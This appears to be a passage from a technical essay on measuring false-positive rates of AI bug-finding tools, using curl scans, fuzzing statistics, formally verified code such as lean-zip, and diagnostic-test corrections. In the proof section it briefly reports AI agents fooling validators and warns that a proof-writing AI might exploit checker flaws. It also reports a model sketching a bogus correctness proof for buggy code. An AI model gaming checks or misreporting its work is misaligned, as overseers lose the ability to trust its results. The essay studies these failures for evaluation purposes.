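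The auditors and curl's developers also disagreed about some findings. Trail of Bits listed one issue as high severity and unresolved, which Stenberg considered misleading. An audit report therefore can't serve as an answer key until somebody has settled such disputes, as maintainers do for reports from an AI system.

Some flaws in curl remained after both audits. In December 2024, curl fixed one that was 9,039 days old, or almost 25 years. Another, fixed in 2026, dated from a version released in March 2001, SecurityWeek reports. This flaw could make curl's library reuse a connection after an application had changed its identifying certificate, so a request might be sent under the wrong identity. Other software has also had long-lived flaws. The FreeBSD overflow that Mythos exploited was 17 years old, and AISLE advertises a memory flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had lasted 19 years.

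### Mythos searches curl

In spring 2026, Anthropic promised Stenberg access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. He never got it, so someone else with access ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", where "confirmed" meant only that the AI system had reread the source code before recording each finding. curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, Stenberg classed three as false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one as "just a bug". All four are false reports under the definition used here, though the last identified a real defect.

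The report also described about twenty bugs without labelling them vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them and assumed the system used a high certainty threshold.

The report's most interesting line for anyone who wants a clean target is "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found." This claim covers only one class of flaw. curl builds text in buffers with a maximum size, sets limits on the numbers it reads, and caps the size of servers' responses. The report argued that these defences systematically prevent the usual memory errors. It listed HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol, among the areas it had covered.

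The claim was wrong. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* describes a use-after-free (code that uses memory after the program has released it) in how curl handles HTTP/2. It affected every version from 7.44.0, released in 2015, to 8.21.0, so it was in the code that Mythos searched. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes another, also in HTTP/2, which affected the latest release at the time of the scan. Both are low severity and occur only in unusual circumstances. Neither involves an oversized response or an out-of-range number, so the defences listed in the report wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

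curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, Stenberg reported, a record for a single release. Mythos had found one of the 18.

### AISLE searches after an empty result

On 24 August 2026, Stenberg posted that Mythos could not find any more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system, and the next day Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29".

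Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that curl's team accepted six of the 29 reports as low-severity vulnerabilities within days. One let a website set a cookie for a domain it should not control. AISLE counts only one of the 29 as a false positive, which would make the other 22 bugs but not vulnerabilities.

Fort presents this as further evidence that the system matters more than the model. His claim has some support, because Stenberg published the empty results first and curl's team, not AISLE, decided which findings were vulnerabilities. But Fort doesn't compare the time and computing power used in each search, and AISLE's staff were using a tool they knew well.

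For clean targets, it hardly matters which tool is better. Two capable systems reported nothing on code that contained at least six vulnerabilities.

AISLE's August search didn't find everything either. At Stenberg's request, the company then audited curl with an improved version of its product, and it says this audit found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities published with the October release. Shortly before the release, Stenberg (2026) had announced 22 in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. On 14 October, he published AISLE's audit report, curl's fifth from outside experts. Over about a year, AISLE had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group.

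Then, in November, Anthropic's scanning service produced the 45 reports from which curl confirmed five more vulnerabilities.

| Search in 2026 | Vulnerabilities that curl accepted |
|---|---|
| Mythos, early May | 1 |
| Mythos and Codex Security, by 24 August | 0 |
| AISLE, late August | 6 |
| AISLE's audit, published in October | 18 |
| Anthropic's scanning service, November | 5 |

Some of the later findings may concern new code, since curl's developers merge about ten commits a day. But most probably concern older code, because curl's flaws usually stay in the code for a long time. The table gives no reason to expect that another search would find nothing.

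The flaws that remain seem mostly minor, since almost all the recent ones are of low severity and depend on rare combinations of settings. But in September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the scanning service to find a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run its own code on a victim's computer. An attack would need the victim to upload a file of about the right size to that server, and Stenberg expects most attempts to end in a crash. The curl project still rated the flaw as high severity, only the third since 2021, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The flaw was probably in the code that the two empty lists covered, because it was in a released version when Tong reported it on 15 September, and even the newest release at that time, 8.22.0, had come out only nine days after Stenberg posted about those lists.

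### Chance of a failure after testing

Fuzzing allows a more precise statement than an audit does, because a fuzzer produces inputs by a known procedure and the number of inputs is on record. Suppose that an unknown share θ of the inputs a fuzzer generates would crash a program. A *uniform prior* treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first test. If *n* independent inputs then cause no crash, Bayes' rule gives θ the probability density

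(*n* + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ,

which is concentrated near zero when *n* is large. The chance that the next input crashes the program is the average of θ under this density:

1 / (*n* + 2).

A fuzzer that tries 10,000 inputs a second tests about six billion in a week. If none causes a crash, the chance that the next one will is about one in six billion.

That is much less reassuring than it sounds, because another week of testing will run another six billion inputs. By the same reasoning, the chance of getting through *m* more inputs without a crash is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). When *m* equals *n*, this is almost exactly one half, so after a week without a crash, a second week has about an even chance of producing one.

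The result also depends heavily on the prior. The uniform prior gives zero probability to θ being exactly zero, so under it no amount of testing can show that the program never crashes. If we instead start with even odds between "no input crashes it" and the uniform prior, the same *n* tests raise the odds that no input crashes it to *n* + 1 to 1, or about six billion to one.

The tests are identical in both cases. The second person is nearly certain because they assume that a flawed program would crash on a fair share of its inputs, but many vulnerabilities don't cause crashes that often. If a crash requires one particular value in eight consecutive bytes, randomly chosen bytes will match it about once in 18 quintillion attempts. Six billion tests have about a one in three billion chance of finding it.

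An attacker who reads the program can see which eight bytes it compares and send the right ones on the first attempt. The formula doesn't apply to this attacker, because θ is the share of crashing inputs among those the fuzzer generates, and the attacker isn't choosing from them at random. An AI bug-finding agent also reads the code and chooses its inputs, so a low estimate from fuzzing is no evidence that the agent's report is false.

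### Estimating how much a fuzzer has left to find

The formula also ignores everything about an input except whether it caused a crash. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies methods from ecology to what the program did on every input. An ecologist who has caught 1,000 insects and keeps finding new species knows that many more species remain uncaught. In software testing, each input corresponds to a caught insect, and the path it takes through the program can serve as its species.

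Böhme estimates the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next input will take a path the fuzzer hasn't seen. The simplest estimate is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. The discovery probability is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability, because such an input has to show new behaviour, but most new behaviour is harmless.

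In one of Böhme's experiments, the discovery probability was about two in 100 million after 100 hours. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would still find one or two new paths a day. But the raw estimate was unstable and could change by orders of magnitude within seconds. Smoothing reduced the swings but generally made the estimate too high, which is safer than making it too low.

Many fuzzers also break the assumption that all inputs come from the same source. They save inputs that reach new code and create variations on them, so later inputs differ from earlier ones. This usually helps a fuzzer find flaws but makes the statistics harder to interpret.

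A more basic limit is that a fuzzer never finds flaws it can't trigger or detect, however long it runs. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme gives the example of an Android app with a vulnerability that appears only after an event such as a low-battery warning, which a fuzzer may be unable to simulate. Böhme concludes that the estimate covers only detectable vulnerabilities within the fuzzer's reach, or the risk from an attacker with an equally powerful fuzzer.

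A fuzzer that doesn't set up the conditions for a flaw can run for years without finding it. The two HTTP/2 flaws in curl, which OSS-Fuzz has tested continuously since 2017, are good examples. A standard memory checker would detect CVE-2026-10536 as soon as it occurred, but it occurs only if an application uses one of curl's "extremely rarely used" options. CVE-2026-18924 occurs only if a server sends data that nobody requested and the application has installed a special function to accept it.

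A fuzzer can also run faulty code without detecting the fault, because most fuzzers look for crashes and memory errors. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only about a sixth of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities. A memory checker would probably miss most of the others. For example, sending a cookie to the wrong website doesn't make curl crash.

AI agents have also found flaws that fuzzers can detect but had missed. Wang and colleagues ran agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz supports. They confirmed 25 previously unknown flaws, 22 of which GPT-5 found. The same kind of memory checker that fuzzers use detected these flaws, so the agents must have succeeded by trying different inputs. Current models would probably find more.

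### Which claim each ground supports

None of these grounds can show that a large program has no flaws at all. They support narrower claims.

| Reason for calling the code clean | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The original attack fails after a repair | That input no longer triggers the flaw |
| Reviewers understand the cause and have checked the repair | The code is free of that particular flaw |
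| Nobody has recorded a flaw | No known flaw on the date of the check |
| Experts or AI systems have searched the code | No known flaw, and probably fewer of the kinds they find easily |
| A fuzzer has run for a long time without a crash | Inputs generated in the same way rarely trigger a flaw that the fuzzer can detect |

An evaluator can rely on a reviewed repair to answer a narrow question, such as whether the username can overflow a particular buffer, even if the rest of the program has many other flaws. The repair does not establish whether the program as a whole is vulnerable.

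The claim that a program has no flaws of a given kind is easiest to defend when the program lacks the feature those flaws require. curl doesn't send queries to a database, so any report of an SQL injection in curl itself is false. The curl project also plans to remove the HTTP/2 feature behind CVE-2026-18924, and once that code is gone, any report of a flaw in it will be false. These tests are easy, though, because they contain no hard negatives, meaning safe code that looks vulnerable.

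If the only reason to consider code clean is that nobody knows of a flaw in it, evaluators can check each report by hand before calling it false. They can also record the exact version and date, keep the rejected reports, and compare them with vulnerabilities that the project publishes later. Suppose evaluators had accepted the Mythos report in May 2026 and used curl as a target free of memory errors. If an agent had then reported the use-after-free from 2015, they would have counted a correct report as false, and might not have noticed until curl published the flaw.

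## What a formal proof does and does not guarantee

Fuzzing and auditing provide evidence only about the cases they cover. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which makes proved software the strongest candidate for a known-clean target. But a proof establishes one stated property of one piece of code, and it depends on other software that nobody has proved correct.

### What the computer checks

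A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do and under what conditions. A *machine-checked proof* is a chain of logical steps from the code to the specification, written so that a program called a *proof checker* can confirm each step. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, as long as every step passes.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a small example from a Zstandard decompressor written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Some Zstandard blocks hold a single byte for the decompressor to repeat, so it reads the block's first byte. A C program that did this with an empty block would read memory outside the block. The proof that the block is never empty at this point has two steps. The decompressor always requests one byte for a block of this type, and the function that fetches the block either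 returns exactly the number of bytes requested or stops with an error. The first byte therefore exists whatever file an attacker supplies.

A proof guarantees very little if the specification is weak. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, gives the example of a function named `inc` that subtracts 1. The function is provably correct if the specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

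Even with a good specification, the guarantee holds only if the *trusted computing base* is correct. This includes the compiler, which turns the proved code into machine instructions, and the *runtime*, which allocates memory and reads files while the program runs. It also includes the proof checker and the proof's assumptions about the operating system and hardware. The specification is part of it too, because a proof can't show that the specification says what its writers meant.

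### The lean-zip theorem

zlib is a C library that countless systems use to compress data. Kim Morrison, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude convert zlib to Lean and prove properties of the result. Claude needed little human guidance and had no special training in proofs, according to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in the experiment's success.

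The main theorem about the new program, lean-zip, is that for every compression level *l* and all data *d* smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

Decompression always restores the original data. The size limit is a side effect of how Claude built the proof. By June 2026, Lean (2026) showed a version that replaces the limit with a maximum size chosen by the caller.

The theorem covers only compressed data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it gives no assurance about a malformed file from an attacker. It also doesn't guarantee that the compressed data is in zlib's format, since a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem. The evidence for the format is that lean-zip passed zlib's existing tests.

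### What 105 million executions found

In April 2026, a blogger had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend and published the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). The blogger first removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library. An agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers with memory checkers for about 19 hours, used static analysers, and wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found no memory flaw in the verified code, but two flaws outside it.

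The first was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*, with the extra 24 for a header. This sum is held in 64 bits, so it wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a ZIP file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of compressed data, the sum comes out as 23, and the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte file could trigger the flaw, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

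The second flaw was in lean-zip's archive parser, which opens ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. It requested as much memory as the file specified, without checking that figure against the file's real size. A tiny file that specified several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The usual `unzip` program checks the size first. The same check in lean-zip would also have stopped the ZIP file that triggered the first flaw, but the runtime would still have been faulty for other programs.

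The post's title annoyed some readers. The computer scientist John Regehr had described the work as taking formally verified code and finding real problems in it. Weissenbacher (2026) objected that the problems were in unverified code. He conceded that the crash was arguably a problem in the verified code, but attributed it to a missing specification. Defenders of the title answer that people run whole programs, and that an attacker who gets in through the runtime does just as much damage.

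Both sides agree that the theorem still holds and that the program was nonetheless vulnerable. The vulnerability is what matters for measuring false reports, because a report of either flaw is true. Evaluators who had treated all of lean-zip as clean would have counted both reports as false.

The blogger's account of the set-up mistakenly described the code left after the removals as purely verified, implying that any bug in it would be an error in verified code. That code included the archive parser, which had no theorems even before the removals.

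### Flaws around other proofs

Regehr had helped run an earlier test of this kind. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the programs' output. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

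One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Six bugs made CompCert silently produce programs that gave wrong answers, and all six were in a part that the proof didn't cover. Two more came from its description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the maximum size of a number within one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, which the next tool in the chain rejected. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues could find no wrong answers from the development version, despite about six CPU-years of testing. CompCert's optimisation stages were proved correct, and every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages.

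*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications.

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the proved protocols (the rules the servers follow to agree with one another) and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four unproved systems, but they warn against comparing the totals because the unproved systems had far more features and users.

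One of the 16 was a command-injection flaw in a system called Verdi. The server used line breaks to separate commands but didn't distinguish them from line breaks in a client's own text, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. An evaluator who knew only that Verdi had a proof might have marked a report of this flaw as false.

Another Verdi bug occurred in a function that the tools had generated from proved code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server trying to help it catch up ran out of stack space and crashed. The proof covered the function's result, not the memory needed to compute it. So a report of a bug in a proved function can be true.

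The verification process had flaws as well. In IronFleet, another of the three systems, the researchers changed seven lines to disable the protection against carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require that protection. IronFleet's developers said they already knew this and didn't consider it a bug. IronFleet's build tool also failed to detect the message that the prover had crashed, so it accepted any program after a crash.

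Sometimes the proof covers a design instead of the program. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, proved in a simplified model that every transaction the system accepts can pay its fee. The C++ implementation differed from the model, and a server on the test network crashed because a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The company later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

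### When the checker accepts a false statement

Lean can work out the result of a function from its logical definition or by running compiled code. The two results should agree, but in September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a case where they didn't.

The case involved a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte starting at an extremely large position, the compiled code returned the whole text, although the function's logical definition gives an empty one. Combining the two results proves that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem almost immediately. The flaw affected stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fully fixed it within five days of the report.

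This casts doubt on proofs that use `native_decide`, a command that makes Lean trust the result of compiled code. It doesn't affect proofs that rely only on Lean's *kernel*, the small core that checks each logical step. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, so a reader can see whether a proof depends on compiled code.

The kernel had a separate flaw in July, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could make it accept a false theorem. Lean (2026) plays down the danger in its release notes because such a program already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. Comparator, the tool recommended for checking proofs from people who might cheat, was unaffected.

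Neither flaw is evidence against lean-zip's theorem, but both matter when an AI system writes the proofs. A system rewarded for passing the check might exploit a flaw in the checker, much as XBOW's agents fooled its validators. De Moura's February statement that "A proof cannot be gamed" is therefore true only of a valid proof. Evaluators can run the proof through several independently written kernels, as de Moura recommends, and list its assumptions. They should also look for `sorry`, the word that makes Lean accept a statement without proof.

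### Scoring reports on proved code

These cases suggest a procedure for using proved code as a control:

1. Write down the proved property, its conditions and the exact version of the code, and check the proof again.
2. Give the AI system the code without the proofs, and restate each of its reports as a claim about a particular input and what happens to it.
3. Count a report as false only if its claim contradicts the proved property.
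4. Leave all other reports unscored unless somebody investigates them.

With lean-zip's original theorem as the property, four possible reports would score as follows.

| Report | Relation to the theorem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 70,000-byte file loses its last byte when lean-zip compresses and decompresses it | Contradicts it | False |
| A tiny ZIP file makes the archive parser run out of memory | Concerns unproved code | Unscored |
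| A malformed compressed file makes the decompressor return wrong data | Concerns data that the compressor didn't produce | Unscored |
| Decompressing a valid 900-megabyte file exhausts the computer's memory | Concerns memory use, not the result | Unscored |

The first report is a claim that decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) differs from *d* for some *d* of 70,000 bytes. The theorem rules this out for every *d* below the limit, so evaluators can reject the report without running anything. But if the report includes a working demonstration in which a file comes back a byte short, the fault must lie in the compiler, the runtime or some other trusted part, and evaluators need to find it before they score the report.

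The second report is the denial of service that the Claude agent found. It is true, but the theorem can neither confirm nor refute it. The third report involves an input that the decompressor's proof doesn't cover, so a list of proved files isn't enough.

Few vulnerability reports would contradict lean-zip's theorem, since AI systems mostly look for memory errors and similar weaknesses, not files that change after being compressed and decompressed. The small Zstandard proof would be more useful because it would directly contradict a report that an empty block makes the decompressor read outside its memory at that line.

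The number of unscored reports should appear beside the result. If a system makes 20 reports and two contradict the proved property, those two are false, but the other 18 are unscored and could be true or false. Evaluators can reduce the unscored share by asking the system only about the proved property.

Known-clean targets need vulnerable versions for comparison. One way to make a vulnerable version is to change the code so that it violates the proved property, then find an input that triggers the violation. A failed proof isn't enough evidence of a flaw, because harmless code changes can also make a proof fail.

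The lean-zip experiment resembles such a test, but it didn't count false reports. The post lists the flaws the agent found, but not the suspicions it raised and dropped. Category Labs did record mistaken reports, though on code without a proof. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the faulty C++ function, it missed the real bug and reported an invalid one. Given a formal specification, it first sketched a bogus proof that the function was correct. It found the bug only when the company explicitly asked for a counterexample.

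### Why proved targets are rare

Proofs have taken a lot of work. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C, as ImperialViolet recounts. AI is reducing that work. Several models could prove in about 20 minutes that the Zstandard program builds its decoding tables correctly. Category Labs spent four person-weeks on its fee proof in July 2025 and thinks AI could now cut that to less than one. But it finds that AI systems often need days for a proof, and sometimes spend them trying to prove something false.

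Proved code can also differ from the software people want to test. The models had to change the Zstandard program's table-building code to complete their proofs, because its step-by-step style was hard to reason about. The finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one. An AI system that makes no false reports on such code might still make many on ordinary C. Evaluators could use seL4 or Category Labs' C++ functions instead, but a model's training data probably includes the fact that seL4 is proved.

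Recognition is also a problem for less famous programs. Nobody told the agent that lean-zip had proofs, but it credited Lean's type system with eliminating whole classes of memory errors in its final assessment. That reasoning may be sound, but a model could reach the same verdict from the programming language alone. Evaluators could test for this by giving the agent a second Lean program with a deliberate flaw and checking whether it reports no flaws there too.

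## Calculating a false-positive rate when some clean targets are not clean

Few real programs have been proven free of flaws, so most sets of clean targets probably include some with a flaw nobody has found. If evaluators divide the number of reported targets by the total number of targets, a small set can produce a misleadingly low rate by luck, which a larger set would fix. Wrong labels also distort the rate by making any useful tool look worse than it is, and adding more targets with equally unreliable labels doesn't help.

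### No false reports in *n* targets

Suppose first that every target really is clean. If a tool reports a clean target with probability *f*, the chance that it reports none of *n* independent targets is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains that medical researchers use the same formula when a small trial shows no side effects. When *n* is large, the limit is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

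| Clean targets with no false report | 3/*n* | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut only for samples above 30. With only a few targets, such as the five controls David and Gervais used, evaluators need the exact formula. A single false report raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so one false report on 100 targets is compatible with a true rate as high as about 4.7%.

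*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they trust a report of zero side effects. For a bug-finding agent, the equivalent question is how much of the code it read.

### Many functions from few projects

The formula assumes that the tool's verdicts on different targets are independent. Functions from the same project break this assumption because they share authors, libraries and conventions. A tool that mishandles one convention can be wrong about hundreds of functions, as CodeQL was with GPAC's null pointers.

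Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*,

1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the average number of functions per project and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a project. ρ is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of functions by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent targets they are worth. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, applies this correction to model evaluation.

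Repeated runs on one target need the same correction, where *m* is the number of runs per target. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent understates the error. The values of ρ below are invented for illustration.

| Test with no false reports | ρ | Design effect | Worth in independent targets | 95% upper limit |
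|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 functions from 300 projects | 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 300 functions, 10 from each of 30 projects | 0.3 | 3.7 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 300 functions, 100 from each of 3 projects | 0.3 | 30.7 | 10 | 26% |
| 100 runs, 20 on each of 5 targets | 0.8 | 16.2 | 6 | 38% |

Repeated runs still show how often a customer who runs the tool 20 times would get a false report, but not how the tool would perform on other code.

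Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test with no false reports, because every verdict is the same. Standard error formulas don't help either. The one in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which adjusts for related questions, gives an error of zero when every score is identical, as if the rate were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal curve for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count projects instead of functions. The 300 functions from 30 projects then support a limit of 9.5%.

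### How hidden flaws change the rate

Now suppose that some of the supposedly clean targets are vulnerable. Four quantities matter:

- *d* is the share of supposedly clean targets that hold a flaw.
- *s* is the chance that the tool reports such a target.
- *f* is the chance that the tool reports a target that really is clean, which is the true false-positive rate.
- *q* is the observed rate, the share of all supposedly clean targets that the tool reports.

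The observed rate mixes the two kinds of target:

*q* = (1 − *d*)*f* + *ds*.

Solving for the true rate gives

*f* = (*q* − *ds*) / (1 − *d*).

If a tool reports flaws in 100 of 1,000 supposedly clean targets, its observed false-positive rate is 10%. But if 50 of the targets (5%) do contain a flaw and the tool reports 80% of flawed targets, 40 of its 100 reports concern flawed targets. The other 60 concern the 950 clean ones, so the true false-positive rate is 60/950, or about 6.3%.

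A stronger tool reports 95% of flawed targets and only 1% of clean ones. On the same set, it reports about 47.5 flawed targets and 9.5 clean ones, so its observed false-positive rate is 5.7%. About 83% of its apparent false reports are true. This assumes that each report on a flawed target identifies the real flaw, which may not always be the case.

The stronger tool makes about a sixth as many false reports as the first one, but its observed rate is more than half as high. The error in the observed rate explains this:

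*q* − *f* = *d*(*s* − *f*).

The term *s* − *f* is the net score used earlier for patched pairs. Hidden flaws inflate the measured false-positive rate more for tools that are better at telling flawed code from clean code.

| Tool | *s* | *f* | Observed rate *q* | Apparent false reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| First example | 80% | 6.3% | 10% | 40% |
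| Stronger tool | 95% | 1% | 5.7% | 83% |
| Perfect tool | 100% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

A test set that was good enough for one generation of tools can therefore be unfair to the next. The hidden flaws made no difference when *f* was 50%, but when *f* is 1% they account for most of the observed rate, and no further improvement in the tool can bring that rate much below 5%. Hidden flaws can also reverse the ranking of two tools. A weaker tool that reports 10% of flawed targets and 2% of clean ones has an observed rate of 2.4%, which looks better than the stronger tool's 5.7%, even though the weaker tool makes twice as many false reports.

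Evaluators who estimate *s* from a benchmark of known vulnerabilities will probably set it too high, because *s* is the chance of reporting a flaw that everyone else has missed, and such flaws are likely to be harder to find. If they assume 80% in the first example when the right figure is 50%, they will calculate a false-positive rate of 6.3% instead of the correct 7.9%.

### Bounds for an unknown *d*

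Nobody knows *d* exactly, since anyone who did could remove the flawed targets. Evaluators can instead calculate *f* for a range of plausible values and publish the range. For an observed rate of 10%, the true rate would be:

| Share with hidden flaws (*d*) | *s* = 50% | *s* = 80% | *s* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
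| 10% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

Evaluators can place *f* between 5.3% and 10% without knowing *s* if they are confident that *d* is at most 5% and that the tool is at least as likely to report flawed code as clean code. The limit on *d* has to come from evidence about how often clean labels of that kind are wrong, such as the incomplete repairs in CyberGym, and not be chosen to make the tool look good.

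The observed rate also limits *d*. If *s* is 80%, a *d* of 15% would by itself produce an observed rate of at least 12%, so an observed rate of 10% makes that combination implausible. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100 reports on 1,000 independent targets, *q* could be from about 8% to 12%, which turns the 6.3% estimate into a range of roughly 4.5% to 8.4%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

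Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive results is a bad estimate, and gave a correction. In the symbols used here, it is

*d* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

which is the hidden-flaw formula solved for *d*. Evaluators can't apply it to the tool they are testing, because they would need to know *f* already. They need another tool whose *s* and *f* they have measured on other code. If that tool reports 80% of flawed targets and 2% of clean ones, and it reports 6% of the new set, then *d* is 4/78, or about 5%. They can use this figure to correct the observed rate of the tool under test.

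The correction works only if the second tool's *s* and *f* are the same on the new set as on the code where evaluators measured them. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population, and advise considerable caution about manufacturers' figures. A scanner vendor's figures deserve the same caution. One warning sign is a negative *d*, which would result if the second tool reported vulnerabilities in only 1% of the new set, less than its supposed false-positive rate.

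The correction also increases uncertainty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By the paper's formula, about four fifths of the variance arises because an earlier study measured the test's specificity on only 32 uninfected people. Measuring the second tool's false-positive rate on only 32 clean functions would add the same kind of uncertainty to an evaluator's corrected estimate.

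### The Hui–Walter method

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a method that requires no known error rates. It uses two tests on two populations in which the disease is not equally common. For code, the method has six unknowns: *s* and *f* for each of two tools, and *d* for each of two sets of targets. Each target has one of four outcomes: both tools report it, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. The four counts for a set add up to its fixed size, so only three of them are independent. The two sets together provide six independent counts, which is just enough to estimate the six unknowns.

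The equations have two solutions, because swapping "flawed" and "clean" throughout fits the data equally well. Evaluators choose the solution in which the tools do better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 72% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the newer test had a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Their estimates of how often each test missed the disease were close to those from an earlier study of patients with infections confirmed by laboratory culture.

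The method needs three assumptions, and each is awkward for code:

- The two sets must differ in how many targets are flawed. Lewis and Torgerson note that the method can perform very poorly when the shares are similar, so two sets of supposedly clean functions won't do.
- Each tool must have the same *s* and *f* in both sets. If one set contains famous vulnerabilities and the other contains flaws that everybody missed, *s* will almost certainly differ.
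- The tools' errors must be independent once the true state of the target is fixed. If one tool wrongly reports a clean function, the other must be no more likely than usual to report it too.

Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests, which are too similar to fit that description well.

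### Why AI tools make the same mistakes

Two AI tools are often more alike than two skin tests, because products from different vendors may run on the same model, and different models are trained on much of the same public code and text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors shared by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though on only 46 questions.

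This evidence is indirect. Two wrong yes-or-no verdicts on a target are always the same, so the question for bug-finding tools is whether they are wrong about the same targets. There is less direct evidence of this, but several models in AISLE's FreeBSD test made the same mistake about a negative length.

Shared errors can badly bias the Hui–Walter method's estimates. Suppose a set of 1,000 targets has no hidden flaws, and each of two tools wrongly reports 100 of them. If the tools' errors were independent, their reports would have about 10 targets in common. Because the tools make similar mistakes, their reports have 60 in common. On a second set, entirely of vulnerable code, each tool independently reports 80% of the targets.

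Under this method, the only possible explanation for the extra agreement is that many of the 60 targets are flawed. The method estimates that about 9% of the clean set holds a flaw and that each tool's false-positive rate is about 2.9%, when the true figures are zero and 10%. Both tools therefore look more accurate than they are, and a reader could not detect the error from the counts.

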